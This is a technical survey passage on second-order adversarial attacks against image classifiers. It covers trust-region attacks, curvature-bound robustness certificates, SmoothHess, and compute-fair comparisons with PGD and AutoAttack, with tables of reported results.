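1. Choose a rival class i. The default is the class with the smallest value of (z_y − z_i)/‖∇(z_y − z_i)‖, which would be the class with the nearest decision boundary if the logits were linear. A harder version of the attack picks the class with the largest value.
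2. At the current image, build the quadratic model m of the margin f = z_y − z_i, and minimise it over steps δ no longer than the current radius r.
3. Add δ to the image and clip the pixels to the permitted range.
4. Compute the ratio q = [f(new image) − f(old image)] / m(δ).
5. If q is above 0.9, replace r with min(ηr, r_max), where η > 1. If q is below 0.5, replace r with max(r/η, r_min). Otherwise keep r.
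6. Stop if the label has changed. If not, return to step 2.

The algorithm as printed contains two mistakes. The numerator of its ratio subtracts the new margin from itself, so the ratio is always zero and the radius always shrinks. The paper's text gives the correct ratio. The rule for shrinking the radius also uses min where it needs max, which would let the radius fall below its lower limit. Separately, one of the paper's equations maximises the margin instead of minimising it, which would make the original label more secure.

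In the example above, the full-length step has a ratio of 0.04, so the attacker shrinks the radius. The half-length step has a ratio of 0.84, so the radius would stay the same. A textbook trust-region method would also undo the full-length step and retry from x, but this attack keeps every step, even one that raises the margin.

A high ratio doesn't always mean the model is accurate. In the two-class example, the step achieved 12.5 times the predicted improvement, so the attacker would enlarge the radius even though the prediction was poor. That suits an attack, where a prediction error does harm only if the step achieves less than predicted. Clipping can also distort the ratio, so the attacker should evaluate m at the clipped step.

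Computing the ratio takes only one forward pass, which the attack needs anyway to check the label. The gradient at the new image gives a more detailed check, and it is also needed to build the next model. The current model predicts that this gradient will be g + Hδ. At the full-length minimiser in the example, the predicted slope along the second coordinate is −4.98 and the actual slope is +6.80, so the step went too far in that direction.

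Several steps of length r can add up to more than a fixed limit ε on the total change. Enforcing both limits at once means minimising the model over the overlap of two balls, where the exact method for a single ball may fail. It is simpler to solve for the step using only the limit r, then project the total change back into the ball of radius ε.

### What the trust-region attack achieved

Most of the 2018 experiments used the first-order version, which drops the Hessian. For ReLU networks, this doesn't change the model, because the margin's Hessian is zero within each linear region. The ratio then measures how accurate the linear model is, and a low value means that the step crossed into regions where the margin has a different slope.

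Yao and colleagues compared this version with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly replaces the classifier with a linear model and jumps to that model's nearest decision boundary, however far away it is. On a ResNet for CIFAR-10, the trust-region attack reached the nearest class with a change averaging 0.66% of the image's length, against 0.80% for DeepFool. For the farthest class, the averages were 0.99% and 1.71%. The larger difference for the farthest class fits the theory, because a linear model usually becomes less accurate with distance, so limiting the step matters more.

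Yao and colleagues also tested whether the ratio could replace manual tuning, by running the same attack with a fixed radius tuned by hand. On a VGG-16 network for ImageNet, both versions needed an average change of 0.12%, but the largest change for any image was 3.8% with the adaptive radius and 1.2% with the fixed one. They blame the difference on the default thresholds, which they had not tuned.

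The attack is best known for its speed. On VGG-16, its first-order version was up to 37.5 times faster than the Carlini–Wagner attack and needed similar changes to the input. That version does not use the Hessian, so the speedup is not evidence for using it.

To test the Hessian, Yao and colleagues trained an AlexNet variant and a fully connected network (MLP) on CIFAR-10 with Swish, a smooth activation also known as SiLU. Before the attack, the AlexNet variant had 76.6% accuracy and the MLP had 62.4%. They solved the quadratic model with the Lanczos method. The table gives post-attack accuracy in per cent.

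| Steps | AlexNet, first-order | AlexNet, second-order | MLP, first-order | MLP, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.51 | 50.96 | 47.63 | 47.84 |
| 2 | 28.17 | 26.97 | 33.70 | 33.37 |
| 3 | 12.45 | 10.73 | 22.24 | 21.49 |
| 5 | 2.61 | 1.79 | 8.13 | 7.39 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The second-order attack was slightly weaker after one step on the MLP, although Yao and colleagues claim it was stronger at every step. Its largest advantage was 1.72 percentage points, after three steps on AlexNet, and the difference had almost vanished by the tenth step. They also say the second-order attack takes significantly more computation, but they give no timings for it.

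These runs fixed the radius at 1, so they tested the Hessian without the ratio test. The runs with an adaptive radius mainly used networks where the Hessian is zero. The paper therefore doesn't show how well the complete method works, in which the ratio test sets the radius for a quadratic model.

### Proving that no attack is stronger

The ratio test checks only the step the attacker took, so it can't reveal a better attack elsewhere in the ball. Singla and Feizi's length penalty can rule out a better attack if the attacker has a bound on the curvature of the margin at every possible input.

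Let f be the margin between the correct class and one chosen rival, and suppose that no eigenvalue of its Hessian is ever below −K, where K > 0. (They write m for −K.) Add a penalty on length and minimise over all changes, inside the ball or outside:

D(λ) = min over δ of f(x + δ) + ½λ(‖δ‖² − ε²)

This is a lower bound on the margin that any permitted attack can reach, because the penalty term is never positive inside the ball.

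For a general network, computing D(λ) is as hard as the attack itself. But the penalty raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian by λ, so if λ ≥ K the penalised function is convex and gradient descent can find its global minimum.

Suppose the minimiser δ has length exactly ε. The penalty is then zero, so f(x + δ) = D(λ). No permitted change can give a margin below D(λ), so δ is the strongest attack in the ball against that rival class. The argument resembles the one for the trust-region subproblem, but it has no Taylor error because it applies to the network itself.

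To find λ, Singla and Feizi use bisection, raising λ when δ is too long and lowering it when δ is too short. For each λ, they take up to 20 steps of the form

δ ← δ − [∇f(x + δ) + λδ]/(K + λ)

where K now also bounds the positive curvature. With up to 30 values of λ, an attack can take 600 gradients, but it never computes a Hessian at the image. All the second-order information is in K.

The proof fails if δ is shorter than ε at λ = K, because lengthening δ to ε requires a smaller λ, which might leave the penalised function non-convex. In the two-dimensional example with the added 3δ₂⁴, the curvature is never below −4, so K = 4. At λ = 4 the minimiser is (0.125, 0.437), which has length 0.454. The attacker can therefore prove that an attack is the strongest for any ε up to 0.454. For larger ε, a strongest attack still exists, but the attacker can't use this method to prove which attack it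 is.

The proof can succeed only if the slope at the attacked image is at least Kε. The gradient of the penalised function is zero at its minimiser, so ∇f(x + δ) = −λδ. Since δ has length ε, the slope there is λε, and the proof requires λ to be at least K.

Conversely, a change δ of length ε is the strongest possible if the downhill direction at x + δ points straight out of the ball and the slope there is at least Kε. This holds whether the change came from PGD, a quadratic-model solver or any other method. In practice the direction will be slightly off. If e is the remaining gradient, ∇f(x + δ) + λδ, and λ exceeds K, the margin is within ‖e‖²/(2(λ − K)) of the lowest possible in the ball.

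### Which networks have curvature bounds?

Singla and Feizi need an activation σ whose first and second derivatives are bounded. They work out the range of σ″ for three activations:

- softplus: from 0 to 0.25
- sigmoid: from −0.096 to 0.096
- tanh: from −0.770 to 0.770

SiLU and GELU also have bounded derivatives, but ReLU doesn't qualify because its slope jumps. The formulas also assume that each layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, which is true of convolutions but not of attention.

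In a two-layer network, σ″ is the only part of each hidden neuron's contribution to the Hessian that depends on the input. If we set σ″ for each neuron to the value that makes its contribution as negative as possible, the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix can serve as −K.

In deeper networks, the rest of each contribution also changes with the input, so the bound has to multiply the norms of successive weight matrices, and it quickly becomes loose as layers are added. Singla and Feizi compared the bound with the largest eigenvalue they found at test images, using sigmoid networks trained on handwritten digits without a curvature penalty. The bound was 10 times larger with two layers, about 170 times larger with three and about 3,900 times larger with four.

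A different method works for two-layer ReLU networks. Within a given ball, each neuron's input has a known range, and over that range a parabola can stay below or above the ReLU. Adding up the parabolas gives a quadratic function that never exceeds the margin inside the ball, whereas the Taylor model may be too high or too low. The quadratic function may be indefinite, but the S-lemma makes it possible to find the nearest point where it reaches zero.

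### How often did the proof succeed?

The bound K is differentiable, so a developer can add γK to the training loss to get a network with a smaller bound. Singla and Feizi did this on handwritten digits for several values of γ. The table shows how often they could prove that an attack with ε = 0.5 was the strongest possible, and how often they could prove they had found the closest adversarial example. The rival was always the class with the second-largest logit.

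| Layers | γ | Accuracy before attack | Strongest attack proven | Closest example proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 98.77% | 5.05% | 2.24% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 98.30% | 100% | 44.17% |
| 3 | 0 | 98.52% | 0% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 97.60% | 100% | 22.59% |
| 4 | 0 | 98.22% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 95.24% | 100% | 19.53% |

(The paper labels all of these as sigmoid networks, but the accuracy in the last row matches its four-layer tanh network.)

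The slope condition explains the jump from 0% to 100%. For the three-layer network, the penalty reduced the average curvature bound from 3,295 to 2.8. To meet the condition at ε = 0.5, the slope at the attacked image had to be at least 1,647 before the penalty and 1.4 after it. The bound fell mostly because it had been very loose and became tighter, since the largest curvature found at test images fell only from 19 to about 1.

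To find the closest adversarial example, Singla and Feizi minimise ½‖δ‖² + wf(x + δ), which is convex for weights w from 0 to 1/K. If the minimiser lies exactly on the decision boundary, no boundary point is closer. *Fantastic Four* (2019) restates the condition with strict inequalities, which also make the minimiser unique. This proof works only if the slope is at least K times the distance to the boundary. For a network that resists small attacks, that distance is usually more than 0.5, so the proof succeeds less often than the one for the strongest attack.

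The strongest attack can still fail. If it leaves the margin positive, the image is provably robust against that rival at that ε. A positive D(λ) proves the same thing, even when the length of δ is wrong.

### How much accuracy could they certify?

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any successful attack within a given size limit. On handwritten digits with a Euclidean limit of 1.58, Singla and Feizi report certified accuracies of 69.8%, 57.8% and 53.2% for softplus networks with two, three and four layers. They trained these networks with the curvature penalty on attacks from their method. The best rival methods, which propagate bounds on each neuron's value through the network, reached about 45% at each depth.

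These figures cover only attacks towards the runner-up class. Another class could have a closer boundary despite its lower logit, so a complete guarantee needs a proof for every wrong class.

CIFAR-10 was much harder. Networks trained with a curvature penalty but no adversarial training had certified accuracies of 26.5%, 18.3% and 21.1% at a limit of 0.5. They classified only 45% to 50% of unaltered images correctly, and 38% to 40% under PGD attack. For many images, PGD found no successful attack, but the method couldn't prove that none existed.

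Bounding the curvature only near the image raised the average certified distance on handwritten digits from 0.50 to 0.58 for a two-layer sigmoid network with standard training. A simple extension of this method to deeper networks gave no significant gain.

### Later curvature bounds

Entesari and colleagues get tighter bounds on curvature by building them up layer by layer. If an inner function feeds an outer one, the curvature of the combination is at most the inner curvature times the outer slope, plus the outer curvature times the square of the inner slope. They bound the slope of several layers together instead of multiplying the slopes of single layers.

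Their method works directly on convolutions and on networks with skip connections. It also covers the ELU activation at its usual setting, α = 1. ELU's second derivative is undefined at zero, but the method only requires that the slope not change too fast. Other values of α violate this requirement because the slope jumps at zero. They tighten the bound further by measuring how much the gradient can change from its value at the image, instead of between any two inputs.

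With a bound L on absolute curvature, they don't need an iterative solver. For a margin f > 0 with gradient g at x, no change shorter than

(√(‖g‖² + 2Lf) − ‖g‖)/L

can flip the decision. If ‖g‖² ≥ 2Lf, a gradient step of length

(‖g‖ − √(‖g‖² − 2Lf))/L

is guaranteed to reach the decision boundary. For f = 1, ‖g‖ = 4 and L = 2, the two lengths are 0.236 and 0.268, either side of the linear model's estimate of 0.25. The attacker learns that a plain gradient step is close to the best attack without computing a Hessian.

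Entesari and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a curvature penalty. Its accuracy was 61.2%, and its certified accuracy was 49.5% at a Euclidean limit of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 17.0% at 108/255 (about 0.42). On the same architecture, an earlier method that bounds only slopes gave certified accuracies of 36.3% and 7.4% at these limits. With standard training, the architecture had 80.0% accuracy, but they could certify none of it.

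They also tested the guaranteed attacks on a six-layer, fully connected network with 56.19% accuracy. At 36/255, they certified 47.16% of images as robust, and the guaranteed attacks succeeded on another 6.45%. They conclude that the true robust accuracy lies between 47.16% and 49.74%. But PGD had already reduced accuracy to 48.46%, which is a tighter upper limit because every misclassified image it found is a successful attack. The advantage of the guaranteed attacks is that, once L is known, each one takes a single gradient per rival class.

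## Do these attacks beat first-order attacks at equal cost?

A second-order attack can beat a single gradient step, but that is a weak baseline. Building and minimising one quadratic model takes as much computation as dozens of PGD steps, and PGD also responds to curvature because it recomputes the gradient at each step. Most published tests compare the two kinds of attack at equal numbers of steps, so they don't account for the difference in computation.

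### What a fair comparison needs

Both attacks should use the same images, pixel range, norm and limit ε. They should also optimise the same objective, because switching from cross-entropy to the margin can change the result more than adding a Hessian does. Gradients used to estimate curvature should count towards the compute budget. The first-order attack should take many steps, and its step size should be tuned as much as the second-order attack's settings.

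Gradient counts don't account for memory use or parallelism. Double backpropagation keeps the first backward pass in memory, so fewer images fit in a batch. SmoothHess can process its samples in parallel, whereas each PGD step depends on the previous one. Running time on the same hardware is therefore a useful second measure.

Few tests come close to giving both kinds of attack equal computation. In the trust-region test on Swish networks, both versions took the same number of steps, so the second-order version used more computation. Giving the first-order version extra steps would not have made the test fair, because only the size of each step was limited, and extra steps would have allowed a larger total change. Two other comparisons come closer to equal computation. One ran LP-BFGS and the C&W attack for 200 iterations each, and the other gave the Newton and Adam versions of ZOO the same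 slope estimates. Neither showed a clear benefit from using curvature.

### What 20 Hessian-vector products would buy

Suppose an attacker computes one gradient and then 20 Hessian-vector products for the Lanczos method. With double backpropagation, each product takes about as long as two or three gradients, so the whole attack takes as long as 41 to 61 PGD steps. In that time, the attacker could instead do one long PGD run, two runs of 20 to 30 steps from different random starts, or four shorter runs against different rival classes. With forward differences of gradients, each product needs only one extra gradient, so the attack takes as long as 21 PGD steps.

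The second-order attack is favoured most when the score is exactly quadratic. In the earlier example with g = (0.6, 5.6), H = diag(−2, 4) and ε = 1, the minimum is −3.92. The Lanczos method finds it with one gradient and two Hessian-vector products, which together take as much computation as five to seven gradients. PGD with a step size of ¼ reaches −3.89 after five gradients and −3.916 after seven, so the two attacks perform almost equally well. If the attacker uses forward differences, Lanczos needs only three gradients, after which PGD has reached −3.81.

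The condition number κ of the shifted Hessian is only 7 in this example. The number of gradient steps scales with κ, while the number of Hessian-vector products in the Lanczos method scales with √κ. Ignoring constant factors, κ = 400 would take 400 PGD steps or 20 products. Even if each product takes as much computation as three gradients, the Lanczos method would then need the equivalent of 60 gradients, compared with 400 for PGD.

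This argument is weaker for a real network. The extra precision helps only if the quadratic model is accurate across the whole ball. A small ε keeps κ small, and a ball large enough to make the problem badly conditioned also makes the model less reliable.

### The SmoothHess attack test

Torop and colleagues tested their smoothed quadratic model as an attack on 400 MNIST, 400 FMNIST and 200 CIFAR-10 images. Each attack took one step of limited Euclidean length to lower the softmax probability of the predicted class. The first-order attacks moved a distance ε against a gradient, and the second-order attacks minimised a quadratic model within the ball of radius ε. The table gives post-attack accuracy, the percentage of images that kept their original predicted label.

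| Dataset and ε | Smoothed quadratic | Smoothed gradient | SoftPlus quadratic | SoftPlus gradient | Plain gradient | Random step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.25 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 99.8 |
| MNIST, 0.50 | 80.3 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 99.5 |
| MNIST, 0.75 | 48.0 | 48.8 | 51.5 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 99.0 |
| MNIST, 1.25 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 15.8 | 16.3 | 18.5 | 99.0 |
| MNIST, 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 98.8 |
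| FMNIST, 0.25 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 80.3 | 99.3 |
| FMNIST, 0.50 | 46.8 | 49.3 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 98.0 |
| FMNIST, 0.75 | 25.0 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 31.8 | 97.3 |
| FMNIST, 1.25 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 11.0 | 95.5 |
| FMNIST, 1.75 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 66.5 | 69.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 47.5 | 51.5 | 99.5 |
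| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 26.5 | 27.5 | 31.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 23.5 | 29.5 | 34.0 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 21.5 | 96.5 |

The smoothed quadratic beat the smoothed gradient in 12 of the 15 settings, tied in two and lost in one. This comparison isolates the effect of the Hessian, and it is fair in that both attacks can use the same sampled gradients. The plain-gradient attack uses only one gradient.

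Smoothing usually accounts for most of the improvement over the plain gradient. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.2, smoothing the gradient lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, and adding the Hessian lowered it by another 3.5. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 17 and 2 points. On MNIST at ε = 0.5, the Hessian contributed slightly more than smoothing, but the two effects together amount to only ten images.

The differences are also small for a sample of 200 images. An accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, or seven images, which is as large as the Hessian's contribution at ε = 0.2. Testing both attacks on the same images makes the comparison more precise than that, but how much more depends on how often only one attack succeeds. If the quadratic attack alone succeeded on seven images and the gradient attack alone on none, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. If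 the counts were 17 and 10, the split would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

The steady lead across settings suggests that the Hessian helps a little. The SoftPlus results on CIFAR-10 support this, because adding the Hessian lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points at ε = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. On MNIST at ε = 1.75, though, it raised accuracy from 5.0% to 7.5%.

At the largest perturbation limit on CIFAR-10, the smoothed-gradient attack fooled the network on every image, while the smoothed-quadratic attack failed on nine. Torop and colleagues suggest that the network's behaviour is too complex over such a large region for higher-order terms to help. This fits the Taylor error bound, which allows the quadratic model to become less accurate than the linear one beyond a certain distance.

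Torop and colleagues also compared SmoothHess with the network's unsmoothed Hessian, which isn't zero for a softmax probability. They report that SmoothHess gave stronger attacks. This is unsurprising, because the unsmoothed Hessian is computed within a single linear region and misses the kinks that a step of length ε will cross.

None of these attacks takes more than one step. Torop and colleagues designed SmoothHess to explain predictions and used the attacks to check how well it describes the network, so they had little reason to include PGD. But without a comparison to PGD, the test can't show that the attack is worth the computation it requires. If SmoothHess drew one sample per input value of a CIFAR-10 image, it would compute 3,072 gradients, enough for about a hundred PGD runs of 30 steps each.

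The plain-gradient column is also the one-step attack on the cross-entropy loss L. The gradient of the probability p_y is −p_y times the gradient of L, so lowering p_y and raising L give the same attack direction. An attack on the margin would give a different direction for no extra computation and would have been a useful additional baseline.

### Dividing by the curvature

In their 2018 study of large-batch training, Yao and colleagues attacked undefended networks with steps along H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the loss and H is its Hessian. They tested a Euclidean version and a per-pixel version, which takes the sign of each entry of H⁻¹g, as FGSM does with the gradient. They limited perturbations to 0.1 per pixel or 2.8 in Euclidean length on MNIST, and to 0.02 or 1.2 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy after each attack, in per cent.

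| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel, gradient (FGSM) | 60.37 | 15.25 |
| Per-pixel, H⁻¹g | 82.04 | 29.64 |
| Per-pixel, gradient, ten steps | 77.27 | 4.46 |
| Euclidean, gradient | 14.32 | 12.37 |
| Euclidean, H⁻¹g | 33.21 | 22.93 |

The inverse-Hessian attack loses to a single gradient step, even though solving Hδ = g can cost as much as 18 to 27 gradients. On CIFAR-10, ten gradient steps left less than a sixth of the accuracy that the per-pixel Hessian step left. (On MNIST, ten steps did worse than one, which suggests a poorly chosen step size and shows why the baseline needs tuning too.)

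Yao and colleagues also tested the altered images on five adversarially trained versions of each network. The gradient step led to lower accuracy than its inverse-Hessian counterpart in all 24 comparisons, including those on the undefended networks.

The likely reason is that dividing by curvature steers the attack away from the directions in which the loss curves upwards most. The exact step in a Euclidean ball favours those directions, because along an eigenvector of the loss Hessian with eigenvalue μ, it multiplies the gradient by 1/(λ − μ), which grows with μ. If the minimum lies inside the ball, dividing by curvature can still suit a targeted attack on a piecewise-linear network, because that attack minimises a score that curves upwards.

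#### A later version that claims to beat AutoAttack

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, use the same direction in a multi-step attack. They set the derivative of the quadratic model of the loss to zero and conclude that the attack should move along H⁻¹g. The derivative is zero at −H⁻¹g, which minimises the model when H is positive definite. Their change of sign makes the step raise the loss in that case, but H⁻¹ still weights the directions wrongly.

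If the loss Hessian H is indefinite, changing the sign of the Newton step from −H⁻¹g to H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient, can make the attack lower the loss. For g = (1, 1) and H = diag(4, −1), the step H⁻¹g = (0.25, −1) lowers the quadratic model of the loss by 1.125.

The attack approximates H⁻¹g with GMRES, a Krylov method that minimises the remaining error g − Hδ. GMRES doesn't need a symmetric matrix, which helps because the attack estimates products with H from gradient differences, and these estimates can be inconsistent on a ReLU network. After each approximate solution, the attack updates the image, clips it and starts again from the new point.

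Qian and colleagues report that their method outperforms AutoAttack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it can use so much computation that the gain is hard to credit to the Hessian. They say the Krylov subspace can be as small as one twentieth of the input dimension, which is about 39 dimensions for MNIST and 154 for CIFAR-10. Each dimension requires one more gradient, so a single outer step on CIFAR-10 can take as much computation as about 150 steps of PGD.

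The solver also starts from δ = g. If it stops early, the step stays close to an ordinary gradient step, and some of the attack's strength could come from taking many such steps. A version with no Krylov iterations and the same total number of gradients would separate this effect from that of the curvature information.

### An attack whose curvature averages out

The largest reported advantage for a second-order attack comes from Bai Li and three co-authors, who first described the attack in September 2018 in a paper with "second-order" in its title. By November 2019 they had revised that paper into *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, whose listed contributions concern a defence. They published the attack separately in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*.

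They argue that adversarial training often flattens the loss around the original images, so the best Euclidean step there follows the leading eigenvector of the loss Hessian H. To approximate this eigenvector with little computation, they draw a random unit vector d and compute the gradient at x + ξd, where x is the original image and ξ is a small number. Because they assume the gradient at x is zero, the result is approximately ξHd, which is one round of power iteration.

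Under the quadratic model, the gradient at x + d is g + Hd, where d is Gaussian noise and Hd is the curvature term the method is meant to use. To reduce the randomness, the method averages the gradient over many noise vectors, but this also cancels the curvature term. The noise has mean zero, so the average of Hd is zero in expectation and only g remains. With n samples, the remaining curvature term is smaller than in a single sample by a factor of about √n.

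For a loss that isn't quadratic, the average over the samples is a smoothed gradient, and Torop and colleagues class methods that use such gradients as first-order. The attack repeats this step inside PGD, so in practice it is a first-order attack on a smoothed loss, and each step needs one gradient per sample.

#### The norm made the difference

The experiments used MNIST, with perturbation limits of 4.0 in Euclidean length and 0.3 per pixel. The table shows the percentage accuracy after each attack for networks trained with standard adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant that also trains the network to give similar outputs for the original and attacked images.

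| Defence | Trained against | Attacked with | PGD | Noise-averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Euclidean | Euclidean | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| Standard | Euclidean | per-pixel | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Standard | per-pixel | Euclidean | 92.8 | 0.0 |
| Standard | per-pixel | per-pixel | 92.5 | 91.3 |
| TRADES | Euclidean | Euclidean | 91.7 | 81.7 |
| TRADES | Euclidean | per-pixel | 19.7 | 16.9 |
| TRADES | per-pixel | Euclidean | 91.7 | 3.2 |
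| TRADES | per-pixel | per-pixel | 95.6 | 94.7 |

The two largest gains come from networks trained against per-pixel changes but attacked with Euclidean ones. A Euclidean limit of 4.0 lets the attacker turn 16 pixels from black to white, which the per-pixel limit of 0.3 ruled out during training. When training and attack use the same norm, the noise-averaged attack gains about one point, except against TRADES with Euclidean training, where it gains ten.

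The training norm explains why these networks are vulnerable, but not why PGD failed to find the vulnerability. Li and his co-authors found that the gradient during the attacks was much smaller on the TRADES network than on a normally trained one. The noise-averaged attack reached points with larger gradients. Two other defences, one that trains on attacks from several networks and one that treats attacked images as a separate domain, did not show the same effect. When trained against per-pixel changes, they kept about 65% accuracy under both Euclidean attacks.

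PGD, as tested, missed weaknesses that another gradient-only attack could find. This is a good reason to add noise or restarts to PGD, but it isn't evidence for using a Hessian.

The Euclidean limit of 4.0 is also large for MNIST. At 2.0, the paper reports 41.04% accuracy under its attack but gives no PGD figure for comparison. It reports no similar results on CIFAR-10 and suggests this is because adversarial training has trouble flattening the loss in so many dimensions.

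### Does curvature help when the gradient vanishes?

The quadratic model has its clearest theoretical advantage where the gradient is zero, but the benefit depends on why it is zero.

If the gradient vanishes because the softmax is saturated, the Hessian vanishes too. For a two-class network with linear logits and a margin of 20, the gradient and Hessian of the cross-entropy loss both contain the factor 1 − p_y, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Attacking the margin directly solves the problem, because its slope doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident.

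If x is a genuine stationary point of the loss, the Hessian does contain new information. PGD can get that information too, as long as it starts from a random point near x. At a small distance δ from x, the gradient of the loss is about Hδ, so a step of size η changes δ to

δ + ηHδ = (I + ηH)δ

Projecting back onto a Euclidean ball only rescales δ. PGD therefore does power iteration on I + ηH and converges to the direction in which the loss curves upwards most, if η is small enough.

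For example, let H = diag(4, 1) and η = ¼, and start from δ = (0.01, 0.1), almost entirely in the less useful direction. Each step doubles the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 1.25. After ten steps, the first coordinate is 11 times as large as the second, and rescaling δ to stay within the ball doesn't change this ratio.

PGD needs only one gradient per round, though Lanczos needs fewer rounds when the leading eigenvalues are close together. A vanishing gradient is therefore a strong reason not to start PGD exactly at x, but a weaker reason to compute a Hessian.

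### Where curvature could still pay

The SmoothHess results suggest that attackers have the most reason to use curvature when they can take only one or two steps. This situation is rare, because an attacker who can compute Hessian-vector products can nearly always compute more gradients instead. The exception would be an attacker who can get the Hessian with almost no extra computation.

A piecewise-linear network with few classes seems to offer this, since ten backward passes give the Jacobian J and the exact cross-entropy Hessian of a ten-class network. However, the same J supports a better first-order attack. It contains the gradient of the margin over every rival class j, and within the current linear region a Euclidean step can lower that margin to

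(z_y − z_j) − ε‖∇(z_y − z_j)‖

The attacker can compute this number for all nine rivals and target the rival with the lowest value. Suppose two rivals have margins of 1 and 2, with gradient lengths of 1 and 4. At ε = 0.5, the first margin falls to 0.5 and the second to 0, so the second rival is the better target although its logit is lower. As long as the step stays inside the region, an attack that uses a quadratic model of the cross-entropy cannot do better at changing the label.

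Quadratic-model attacks are more promising on networks with smooth activations or attention. The margins of these networks are curved, possibly with large Hessian eigenvalues of both signs, so a first-order attack may need many gradient steps to match what a few Hessian-vector products achieve. The trust-region attack showed only small gains in experiments with Swish activations, but the networks were small. A test on a modern vision transformer, with equal compute for both kinds of attack, would be more informative.

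Quadratic models are less useful for text attacks on language models. Replacing one token with another moves the input to a distant point, so a Taylor approximation has no particular reason to hold. The theory still applies to images given to a vision-language model, because they can change continuously.

But if the attacker wants such a model to produce specific, unlikely text, the gradient doesn't vanish, because the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits has a length of at least about one for each target token with probability near zero. First-order attacks therefore start with a strong signal, and using curvature would have to save enough steps to make up for the extra computation.

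### What robustness evaluations use

AutoAttack combines different losses and search methods instead of using second derivatives. One of its two versions of PGD uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a rescaled margin called the difference-of-logits ratio. The other white-box attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and Square Attack is a black-box random search. Qian and colleagues describe all four as first-order methods, although Square Attack uses no gradients. This combination addresses many of the failures that motivated second-order attacks. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the rescaled margin, and random search can make progress where the gradient is zero.

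The same tools still appear in recent work on defences, such as *S2O* (2026), which proposes an adversarial training method and cites AutoAttack, FAB and Square Attack. In that paper, "second-order" refers to statistics of the network's weights, not to the input Hessian. One reference list can't establish what the whole field does, but this one is consistent with *SORA*, which in the same year described explicit second-order maximisation as too computationally demanding for large problems.

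A second-order attack could be useful as an addition to AutoAttack, even if it couldn't replace it. AutoAttack is an ensemble in which an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds, so adding another attack cannot raise the measured accuracy. The fair test is whether the new attack breaks more of the images AutoAttack misses than extra PGD restarts would with the same computation.

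## Does the quadratic model help adversarial training?

An attacker needs to attack an image only once, but adversarial training has to attack every training image again on each pass through the data, because the network keeps changing. Training on ten-step PGD attacks takes about 11 gradients per update, compared with one for ordinary training. A Lanczos attack with 20 Hessian-vector products would raise that to between 42 and 62, so a network that normally trains in a day would take six weeks to two months.

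Second-order training methods therefore get curvature information from gradients they already have, or use curvature to change the training loss. Unlike attackers, developers can also adjust the weights to make the loss less curved.

Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the loss L with respect to the input. The attack maximises L, so upward curvature helps it and downward curvature limits it.

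### Catastrophic overfitting

The fastest form of adversarial training uses FGSM and computes two gradients per update. It can fail suddenly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, often within one pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM rises and can exceed accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy on unaltered images usually doesn't fall, so a developer who tests only with FGSM won't notice the failure.

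Teymourian and colleagues examined a collapsed network that had trained on FGSM steps of 8/255. Its accuracy was still high for steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply for steps of 2/255. The network had learned to keep the loss low where the training attack landed, but not at smaller steps. Along the step, the loss climbs to a peak and then falls, so a fixed step overshoots the peak. Some attacked images have a lower loss than the originals.

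Random starting points make this failure less likely. N-FGSM, for example, adds more noise than earlier methods and doesn't clip the total change to ε. SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, also estimates where the peak is.

### A step size from two gradients

Let p = sign(g). Since gᵀp = ‖g‖₁, a step of size α along p changes the loss by approximately

α‖g‖₁ + ½α²pᵀHp

As with a step along the gradient, if pᵀHp is negative, the best step size is α = −‖g‖₁/pᵀHp, where the quadratic model peaks. Otherwise, it is the largest size allowed.

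The gradient g′ after the step gives the curvature, because g′ ≈ g + αHp. Solving for pᵀHp and substituting it into the formula for the peak gives

α* = α/(1 − v), where v = pᵀg′/‖g‖₁

Here v is the slope after the step divided by the slope before it. If v = ½, the slope has halved, so it should reach zero at twice the distance. If v = −1, the step went past the peak and should have been half as long. If v is 1 or more, the slope hasn't decreased, so SORA uses the largest step.

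Training already computes the first gradient to build the attack, and the weight update provides the second if backpropagation continues one layer further, to the pixels. By then it is too late to change the current attack, so SORA uses the new step size on the next batch of images. Teymourian and colleagues argue that this works because catastrophic overfitting affects all images at once. They also smooth v with a moving average that gives each new batch a weight of 5%.

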